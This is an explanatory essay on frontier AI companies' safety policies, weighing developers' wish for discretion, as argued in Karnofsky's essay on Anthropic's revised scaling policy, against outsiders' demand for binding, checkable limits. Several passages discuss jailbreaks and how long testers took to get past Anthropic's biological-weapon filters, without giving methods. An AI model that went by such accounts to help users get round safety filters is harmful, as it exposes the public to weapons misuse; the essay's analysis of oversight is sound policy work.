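# Developer flexibility and outside trust in AI companies' safety commitments

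## What does a company decide when it writes a safety policy?

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the risks it finds. Three dangers recur: models that help people make biological weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own. They did so voluntarily, though California now requires its largest developers to publish a framework. A company writing a policy has to decide how much danger it will accept. It also has to decide how strictly the policy will bind it, because its leaders may want to act differently when the danger arrives.

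Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has filters that a novice cannot bypass. Its testers now report that a new model can do this. The filters are eight weeks behind schedule, and a rival is about to release a similarly capable model with weaker filters.

The company's head of safety may know a lot that bears on the choice. The test may have been crude, and the model less useful to a poisoner than its score suggests. The half-finished filters may already stop nearly every attempt. If the rival's model will be on the market anyway, eight weeks of delay may protect hardly anyone. She wants to be free to act on what she knows. A legislator or a biosecurity researcher outside the company sees neither the test nor the filters. He hears a company with money at stake explain why its promise does not apply in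 this case, and a company that was lying or had deceived itself would say much the same. He wants the company to keep its promise or, failing that, he wants some way to check whether its reasons are good.

### The parts of a policy

What the company may do next depends on how it drafted six provisions.

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the wording of twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In the case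 above, OpenAI's baseline would stay the same whatever the rival released, but under Meta's wording a developer could cite the rival's launch as a reason to deny that its own model crosses the threshold.

Safeguards guard against either theft of the model's weights or misuse of the model. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the model, and a thief who copies them can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Once the model is available to users, the company can train it to refuse such requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit who gets access.

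The pause commitment applies when those safeguards are not ready. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development; Cohere's contains neither. A commitment's wording can leave the company an alternative to pausing. In the 2024 version of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind undertook to put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, quotes that sentence in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

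Someone also has to make the final decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether the release goes ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group takes part in this decision, but the company's leadership can override it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both findings come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded survey of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The institute is not neutral, but these findings describe how the companies are organized.

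The revision clause sets out who may change the policy and how. All twelve companies provide for updates, while four have no condition for halting development. Companies need to be able to update their policies because the tests are new, and a policy that nobody could amend would soon require the wrong ones. But in the case of the late filters, the company could also use this power to avoid its commitment, so outsiders will want to know whether it can amend the policy that same week.

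The last element is the escape clause, which lets a company depart from its commitment in stated circumstances, typically when a rival goes ahead without safeguards. The idea is as old as the policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested a clause with strict conditions. The company must believe that other developers' progress poses an unacceptable risk, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If it then continues, it must tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. Karnofsky's sample wording a year later is much shorter. It lets the company stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. He refers readers to METR for fuller language, but the short form on its own leaves out the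 disclosure. That is a large omission, because outsiders would learn from the disclosure that something had gone wrong. Making it would also hurt the company, which in the example would have to tell the government, in the week of its launch, that its product was dangerous.

### A promise about weapons advice, step by step

An if-then commitment combines thresholds and safeguards by promising that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky worked through a detailed example about weapons advice.

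He began with a tripwire, which a model trips if its interactive advice can leave a malicious person with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He then roughly defined the vague terms. The person would likely have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offered the toll of Covid-19 as one point of reference.

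If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, because a company that waits until the ability is plainly there will already have a dangerous model on its servers.

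The hard part is telling whether the "if" has come true. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. A developer can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. It can have human experts play the model over chat to learn which steps novices most need help with, then build quicker tests from the transcripts. Or it can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. The quiz is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but one that passes may still be far from the tripwire. Developers can allow for this by leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the model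 is close to having the ability.

Even a promise that looks mechanical requires judgement throughout. A model may do badly on a test because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it had memorised similar problems, so the head of safety who distrusts her own company's test could be right.

In 2024 all this was preparation for models that did not yet exist, and Karnofsky thought the best models at the time likely lacked the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers in 2025 that could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The company with the late filters is in a worse position because its safeguards are not ready, and the pause commitment exists for that situation.

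### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, discussed the idea with several parties during 2023 and published its account that September, the same month as Anthropic's first policy. METR asked developers to decide five things: the limits beyond which scaling up would be unsafe, the protections needed to stay within them, the tests that would give early warning, the response if protections fell behind, including a readiness to pause, and how others could check. METR hoped the scheme would suit both people who expected dangerous abilities soon, because development would halt when those abilities appeared, and people who thought the fears overblown, because they could expect development to continue.

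METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough. It edited the page a month after publication because readers worried it would be taken as an argument that such policies could replace regulation. Karnofsky said in 2024 that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. So the people who designed these policies saw them as a trial run for rules that someone else would enforce.

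OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework that it marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived in full by AGORA, commits each company to define thresholds of intolerable risk, to set out what it would do if it reached them and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk down. The text makes no exception for what rivals do, but it says the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

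Four more companies signed later. The commitments gave signatories until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework, and twelve of the twenty now have one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, showed the other eight without one in December 2025. Of these, IBM and Samsung had partly met the commitment, IBM with a summary of its existing practices and Samsung with a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six include the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 2026, was still urging both to publish, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that never signed.

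### How tightly can a company bind itself?

Two companies can promise the same safeguard and bind themselves to very different degrees. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

| Degree of binding | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The company's leaders, at any time and without notice | Next to nothing, as it is hard to show that a breach occurred |
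| Public target | The company, by announcing a new goal or date | A visible miss that critics can cite |
| Promise the company can revise | The company, by publishing a new version | Trust among staff, customers and governments, unless the company revises first |
| Fixed procedure | The body named in the procedure, often the board | A record of who skipped which step, and trouble with colleagues who know |
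| Outside body with a veto | Nobody without that body's consent | The release stops, or the company defies the body openly |
| Legal duty | A legislature, or a regulator or court within its powers | Fines, lawsuits or court orders |

The 2026 calls for restraint are statements of intent. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, all three positions depended on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and nobody defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. It is hard to think of anything a company could do in the near term that would count as going back on such a statement.

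Eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline, which was a public target. The only visible penalties have been a place on METR's list and some criticism.

Most of the thresholds and safeguards in the twelve policies are promises that the company can revise. If it publishes the new version before it acts, it technically has not broken its promise. Companies do revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. A revision can strengthen a promise or just tidy its wording, but one version, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally.

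A fixed procedure specifies who must approve a decision, but not what they must decide. The chipmaker NVIDIA scores its models from one to five for risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that scores four needs a detailed assessment and approval from a business unit leader. A model that scores five needs approval from an independent committee, and NVIDIA gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at Elon Musk's xAI that linked a breached threshold to deployment decisions, and it concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

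In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended, citing national security. The department's authority came from export-control rules, not from Anthropic's safety policy. A company that wanted to bind itself this tightly would have to give the power to suspend its models, in advance, to a body it could not overrule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law firm ZwillGen warns its clients that misleading statements may now bring civil liability. But the developer still chooses much of what goes into the framework, so the legal duty is only as strict as the framework's wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve policies, found commitments so vague that a reader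 could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. If the company with the late filters had promised only whatever safeguards it judged appropriate, it could be legally required to follow its own policy and still release the model next week.

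## Why do developers want room for judgement?

The fullest public case for leaving such decisions to people inside the company is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published in February 2026 on the same day as the third version of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first policy, joined full-time in January 2025, and then led the revision that the essay defends, which dropped the pause commitment. In 2023 he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. He writes in the essay that the views are his own and not Anthropic's.

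In 2023, Karnofsky hoped the policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about which risks were real. He says getting one company to pause voluntarily was never a core aim, though one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Karnofsky thinks none of his aims needs an unbreakable promise. If a company has publicly called a safeguard necessary, he argues, it will be embarrassed not to have it, and people will work to avoid the embarrassment.

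Karnofsky judges a commitment by how much it reduces risk relative to the harm it does to the business. Some critics reject this approach because they place no value on the company's business. Karnofsky says he doesn't value it for its own sake either, but he thinks a policy that demands huge sacrifices for small gains will end up doing less for safety. This assumes that risk falls gradually as safeguards improve. Someone who thinks half-measures leave us nearly as badly off as no measures is unlikely to accept his approach.

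### Rules written too early

A company writing its policy in 2023 had to guess which safeguards would matter for models several generations away. If it guessed badly, a rule meant to make it harder to do the wrong thing later will instead make it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky now thinks guessing well is harder than he once supposed.

Suppose the policy in our example requires one kind of filter, and the engineers have since found that watching accounts for suspicious patterns stops more attackers. They still have to finish the filter. This takes people who are often the most safety-minded in the company away from more useful work. Other staff, who find the requirement unreasonable, may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If there are enough such requirements, colleagues may turn against safety work in general.

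Karnofsky draws his evidence from Anthropic's attempts to meet its earlier policy, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, dealt mainly with models that might help people with limited resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put it into effect in May 2025.

The goal that worked was resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks on weapons questions far better than they would have without the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy put pressure on them to do so. But he attributes much of the achievement to coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the production systems and keep running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers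 whose innocent questions were blocked and rule on requests for exemptions. Outside firms that served the models had to run the same filters. All these people had different managers and other work to do, but because the company had declared the goal publicly, the officer in charge of the policy had a reason to press each of them.

Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new policy, also credits the old one with the classifiers. But this claim comes from the same company, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2025 without the policy. It is also uncertain how much protection the filters provide. In the comments beneath the essay, one critic guessed that about ten hours of effort would get an answer to a specific dangerous question, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a weapon. Others replied that the case he had in mind involved a chemical weapon outside the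 scope of the filters. A member of a team that had later got past the biological filters said this took about 40 hours and that the vulnerability had since been fixed. The critic acknowledged that he might be wrong. These are informal remarks, not measurements, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security teams, which Karnofsky thinks was good. It also led the company to concentrate on protecting the model's weights, particularly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy such a large file. He calls this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from a long list of dull improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant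 that even a sophisticated employee with authorized access could not steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, and he suspects Anthropic would have met that lower standard without the new controls.

The next levels were out of reach. People at Anthropic generally took them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He cites RAND, an American research institute, which says that its highest standard of weight security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. The urgency behind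 the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement wasn't triggered.

He concludes from this that goals motivate people most when they are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner will run five kilometres faster if she is trying to beat her own record than if she is trying to beat the world record. Anthropic's old policy instead required whatever it would take to make the risk low. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it chose partly by asking the people who would do the work whether they could do it.

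A company that sets its targets by what it can achieve may meet all of them and still be running an unacceptable risk. Karnofsky accepts this, and wants the policy to continue to state separately what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low. But that statement would not set a deadline for anyone. The argument for achievable targets is a good one about motivating staff, but it does not establish when a model is safe enough to release.

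The evidence also doesn't reflect especially well on developers' judgement. The confusion over ASL-3 came partly from poor drafting, and a sentence saying whether insiders counted would have settled it. The critic who raised the ten-hour figure says he told Anthropic employees for years that nobody could meet a standard that covered state-backed thieves, and that they dismissed him as unqualified. Karnofsky writes that he too thought the standard unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the approach anyway because he expected companies to push back on anything they couldn't do, and thought people would eventually work something out. So at least some people knew the rule was unworkable when the company adopted it. This is a stronger reason to change the rule than to trust the people who wrote it with more discretion.

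### When an honest answer is expensive

The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities in question, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He thinks the policy created this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

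This could easily happen without anyone lying. Reading the test results takes judgement, and in each close call one answer lets the company carry on while the other brings it nearer to a halt. If the assessor leans slightly towards the convenient answer every time, the errors may add up to a final judgement that is far from correct.

Karnofsky favours ending the rule that a company must halt if its risk assessment comes out badly. A safety case exists to show that the company has met some standard, so its writers know the conclusion they need before they start. A Risk Report is supposed to state how high the risk is, whatever that turns out to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the revision's harsher critics, partly agrees, accepting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026) that a report which cannot block a release is more likely to be honest and complete.

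A commenter on the essay, aysja, drew the opposite conclusion. If the threat of a pause put people under such pressure to misstate the risk, aysja argued, we should doubt that the company can govern itself at all, and loosening its commitments makes little sense. aysja also expected the pressure to continue, because commercial success and safety will conflict more as models grow more powerful, and said that nothing will now stop the company from releasing a dangerous one. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the psychological pressure that makes anybody reluctant to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives, and that feeling it does not show that governance has failed.

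This answers an accusation of bad faith, but aysja's point doesn't depend on bad faith. A legislator relying on the assessment is misled to the same extent whether an executive pressured the assessor or the assessor's own hopes biased the result. And a Risk Report that found grave danger would still frighten customers and attract regulators, so Anthropic has reduced the incentive to understate risk but not removed it.

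Lighter penalties for crossing a threshold may still help a good deal. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect as a precaution, without proof that its model had crossed the threshold, and described the burden on its operations as reasonable. The penalty in that case was some filters and extra security, whereas Karnofsky recalls feeling the pressure when the penalty was a halt. This compares one case with one person's recollection, but it is what we would expect if the size of the penalty matters.

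Another way to protect the assessment is to keep the penalty and have someone else do the assessing. An outside assessor with no stake in the launch would have less reason to understate the danger. Karnofsky also wants external review, though he was not ready to make it compulsory for current models. His argument shows that the people who measure the danger should not also be penalized for finding it, but it does not show whether to hand the assessment to outsiders or remove the penalty.

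### Pausing alone in the grey zone

Suppose the company with the late filters keeps its promise and waits eight weeks. Its rival launches with weaker filters, anyone who wants weapons advice goes to the rival, and the company that waited loses sales and perhaps its leading position. METR worried about this in its 2023 proposal, so it suggested an escape clause. Karnofsky says it is not good to get responsible companies to slow down when others won't.

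One reply is that the pause would be a warning. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its product is dangerous is more believable than one that only says so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI, makes this argument against the revision. They think a pause could have pushed others to deal with the race, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect.

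Karnofsky explains developers' wish for room for judgement by what he calls the grey zone. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but also cannot persuade a sceptical outsider that it is high. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported had given ambiguous results. More powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky says that more than nine months after ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone.

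Early supporters of the policies had not planned for this grey zone. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 post in favour of them, predicted that "stronger signs of dangerous capabilities" would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that developers would then either manage the danger or pause. A company in the grey zone also could not honestly make the disclosure in METR's escape clause, because it had to describe the catastrophic risks as immediate. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent the danger but late enough for everyone to be convinced of it.

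If he is right, the old pause commitment would have made the company raise the alarm at a bad time. The commitment applied once the company could no longer show that the risk was low, when it might have had little evidence to give a government beyond its own doubts. He thinks a company that paused in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked deluded, while its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that an offer to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so a company that has fallen behind may have less influence on regulation than one still in the lead.

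aysja took the grey zone as a reason for more caution. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, then no company knows which of its models are safe, and it seems perverse to respond by giving up fixed limits. I find this persuasive as a point about danger, but it does not rescue the pause as a warning. Ignorance may be an excellent reason to stop and still fail to persuade anyone else to stop.

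Another commenter questioned the division into careful and careless companies, since whether a developer is careful depends on what it does, and one that matches a reckless rival's pace is no longer careful. The argument from rivals holds only if the leading company does something safer with its lead than the rival would have done, and outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

Another objection is that the pause commitment was meant to work like nuclear deterrence. A state threatens retaliation to prevent an attack, even though retaliating does no good once the missiles are in the air. The commenter argued that a promise to pause was likewise supposed to discourage the race before any pause came due, so the harm of keeping the promise is no criticism of it. But a pause mainly harms the company that pauses, while retaliation harms the attacker. The prospect of a pause deters a rival only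 if the rival would rather avoid one, perhaps because it would bring regulation down on everyone. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He does not name them, and his account of how rivals and governments would react is a forecast.

He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, which he may adapt for publication, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule, because too much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence compelling. Mowshowitz worries that if nothing requires a company to stay able to pause, it may make no preparations and be unable to seriously consider pausing when the time comes.

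### Would a better rule do?

An escape clause is one way to deal with rivals, and Anthropic's old policy had one. Karnofsky considered keeping the old commitments until the company had to invoke the clause. He decided against this partly because staff would have been working on an achievable plan that was incompatible with the official one. He also expected that announcing the use of the clause would cause no alarm, which would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund object that a company allowed to proceed only if it adds little to the existing danger has a reason to argue that it adds little, even when that is false. They conclude that openly dropping the pause commitment was better than keeping it and planning to use the clause.

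They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would depend on a scientific breakthrough or stop the company while its rivals went ahead. A staffing minimum might still tie people to the wrong project, and a required board vote could tempt assessors to rate a model just below the threshold. But these are much smaller problems than a halt of several years. Mowshowitz would add a firm commitment to keep the practical ability to pause, which a company could make without deciding in advance when to pause.

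Karnofsky's experience suggests that a duty to explain can also work. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Since then, he says, when colleagues have proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone has often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that increase risk without forbidding any particular one. He also accepts specific lists of safeguards where people understand the danger fairly well, as he thinks they do for ASL-3. He objects to fixing the details for dangers that nobody yet understands, but that objection still allows many promises about staff, procedure and disclosure.

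### The company that does not care

The argument so far assumes a head of safety who wants to do the right thing. Karnofsky admits that the same freedom would also let a company do nothing, and that the new policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps without requiring them to be any good. He still hopes that other companies will copy the policy. He argues that strict promises distort the work of careful companies without restraining those with little interest in safety. On his view, a company of the second kind would ignore a strict promise until it began to hurt, then abandon it, which would discredit safety policies in general.

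That leaves out the companies in between, where some people care a great deal and others are busy. Karnofsky's jailbreak story is about such people, and a written requirement helped in that case. He would reply that the help came from a public goal backed by the leadership, and that annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews can enforce such a goal without the threat of a halt. Colleagues at Anthropic have debated whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic but says he can't be confident.

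For companies where hardly anyone cares, he relies on outsiders comparing one company's reports with another's. A good report from Anthropic should make a thin one look bad. He concedes that how strong this pressure is depends on how worried people are about AI. It also depends on whether readers can tell a candid report from a polished one. Mowshowitz points out that a company that promises a strong argument for safety also decides whether its argument is strong. He asks whether people who trust Anthropic to do this would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He also sees a problem with the obvious alternative, giving a government a veto over releases, because the government could use the veto as leverage for other purposes.

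Karnofsky never thought a voluntary policy could improve a company where nobody values safety. In his view, such policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously, and outside pressure may lead a company to hire such people. He adds that regulators who see a company give up its promise to pause might conclude that they can't leave this to the companies, and he thinks they would be right.

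## Why do outsiders want limits they can check?

A biosecurity researcher outside the company with the late filters can want a fixed rule without thinking its head of safety is dishonest, because so much depends on her and her colleagues. They set the threshold and ran the weapons test for it, and the executives who decide whether the model has crossed it also want to launch the model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds this arrangement throughout the developers' voluntary commitments. The companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it, and interpret the results.

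Published test results are hard for outsiders to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can rarely learn from public information exactly how a company ran a test, whether the finding would hold in other conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld bad news. Companies have good reasons to keep some of these details confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret the rest. Governments are not much better placed, because a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on national security. A company may also use a model internally without selling it, and the public might never hear of serious risks from such use. CNAS (2026) therefore wants the law to require companies to disclose them.

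The timing gives outsiders a reason to worry, though none of this shows that the company will judge badly. A promise to hold back dangerous models costs nothing while no model is dangerous. It starts to cost money when the company has finished an expensive model that customers want, and the people interpreting the promise are then those who would gain most from a lenient reading. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, as saying that, as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise an expensive precaution for later always renege when it is time to pay for it. The one exception Yudkowsky allows is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. In Yudkowsky's account, Google broke its word. This evidence is one critic's recollection and can't establish how often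 companies renege.

The DeepMind story also shows that the people who make a promise may no longer be in charge when it has to be kept. In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Rost notes that this triggered no accountability mechanism. Anyone who had trusted the company's policy because of those researchers had no way to hold their replacements to it.

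Meanwhile, other people have acted on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the pause commitment to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspects it also helped raise money. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the commitment had played some part in recruitment, but that voluntary policies were meant to make regulation easier to pass. He would not discuss fundraising. Karnofsky answered a similar complaint in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought there was probably some truth in it, but was surprised that so few people had said who promised them what, or which plans they had based on those promises.

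So there is little evidence that people relied on this particular promise. But a company benefits from any such promise before it has to do anything difficult to keep it. An engineer who joined because of the promise can resign if the company breaks it, but will already have spent years there. A legislator who dropped a bill in 2023 because the companies seemed to be restraining themselves may not have the votes to pass it in 2026.

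### Distrustful outsiders and unsure ones

Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to give justified confidence both to people who are uncertain about AI companies and to those who are strongly sceptical of them. These two groups need different things. For example, the biosecurity researcher might distrust the company with the late filters, while the legislator might not know whether to trust it.

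The researcher needs a limit that would work even if the company were lying, so evidence the company prepared for him, or a promise it can withdraw, would not reassure him much. He wants someone outside the company who can stop the launch, or at least an inspection thorough enough to catch deliberate deception. At present he is unlikely to get even the inspection. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The best current practice matches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible, so even a careful audit today would require the researcher to take the company's word for something.

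Any company can say it takes biosecurity seriously, so the legislator needs evidence that a careless company would find hard to imitate. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, explains that people cannot credibly convey what they privately know when everyone can see they have a reason to bluff. The usual remedy is a costly signal, which someone without the quality in question would be unlikely to send. The company could, for instance, invite hostile experts to attack its filters for a month and let them publish what they find. This would do little harm to a company with good filters but would humiliate one with bad filters.

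A promise can also be a costly signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as such signals, reasoning that whoever makes them will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. But if backing down does a company little harm, a careless company can make the same commitment. A sacrifice the company has already made is better evidence. Mowshowitz, who puts little weight on Anthropic's promises, gives it credit for standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War. He is more hopeful that a company will take a stand now than that it will take one later because it promised to.

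A signal can also lose its value as more companies send it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on its role in the whole system, and that regulators should look for the signals most closely tied to good behaviour. When Anthropic published the first safety policy, the legislator could have learned something about the company from the policy's existence. Now that such policies are common and sometimes required by law, she has to look at what is in them.

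Anthropic's third policy could help the legislator but would do little for the researcher. Chris Painter of METR liked its emphasis on open reporting of risk and on safety plans that the public can verify, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The legislator could compare Anthropic's reports with other companies' and ask an expert whether the reasoning held up. The researcher would get almost nothing he needs, because the company may publish an alarming report and launch anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the policy now contains only statements of intent, so outsiders can only choose whether to trust the leadership's judgment.

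The old policy might not have satisfied the researcher either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky's essay appeared, argued in the comments that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, however clearly the policy stated its conditions.

A limit can also satisfy the researcher without telling the legislator anything useful. Suppose a law required every company to install the same filter before launch, and inspectors enforced it. The researcher would be pleased, but because careful and careless companies would install identical filters, the legislator would learn nothing about how either kind would handle a danger the law had missed.

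### Binding and checkable limits

A limit is binding if a company's leaders cannot drop it on their own. It is checkable if outsiders can find out whether the company kept to it. People often ask for both, but a limit can have one without the other.

| | Outsiders can check it | Outsiders cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A regulator's approval before sale | A secret internal veto |
| Not binding | A public risk assessment | A vague promise to take care |

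In the United States, medical devices that use AI come under the first combination. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence of safety before sale, holds public advisory meetings, and can order a recall or withdraw a device's authorization. Rost rates the agency the strongest of his six cases on accountability. Once a device is on the market, however, the agency relies much more on the manufacturer's own reports.

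A secret veto can reduce the danger without giving either outsider a reason to believe that it has. The company with the late filters might give three biologists on its staff a contractual right to stop any release, and tell nobody outside. That veto may protect the public better than anything else the company does. But if the model goes on sale, the researcher cannot tell whether the biologists approved it, or even whether the company has any biologists.

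Outsiders can check a Risk Report, but it isn't binding. Readers can see whether Anthropic published one and judge its argument, and under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, similarly publishes findings but, as Rost describes it, cannot demand access to a model, require changes, or block a launch. The checking also has gaps, because nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses the institute access.

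A promise to apply whatever safeguards seem appropriate is neither binding nor checkable. Rost would say the same of the developers' voluntary commitments as a whole, since he finds that no outside body verifies them or can impose consequences. His ratings are one person's judgement, as he acknowledges, and he treats the companies' policies as a single case, although some are far more specific than others. California has also attached legal consequences to some of these policies.

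The researcher needs a limit that is both binding and checkable. He has to trust the company if he can't check the limit, and he may be unable to act on a danger he learns about if the limit isn't binding. Checks alone are useful to the legislator, because she may be able to act on what she learns. Two commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about the value of such checks. One defended the new policy because its reports and reviews would help build an auditing profession and prepare for legislation. The other replied that voluntary ways of gathering information would not stop Anthropic from training and releasing more powerful models, which was what it most wanted to do. Both could be right until legislation passes, because the reports could help prepare for it without restraining Anthropic in the meantime.

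### Keeping to the letter

The precision that makes a rule checkable often also lets a company get round it. Suppose the policy requires the filters to block 99 per cent of a published list of dangerous questions. The company can tune the filters to the list and pass the test while leaving a slightly reworded question unblocked. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a checkbox exercise of this kind. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the results of tests the company selected.

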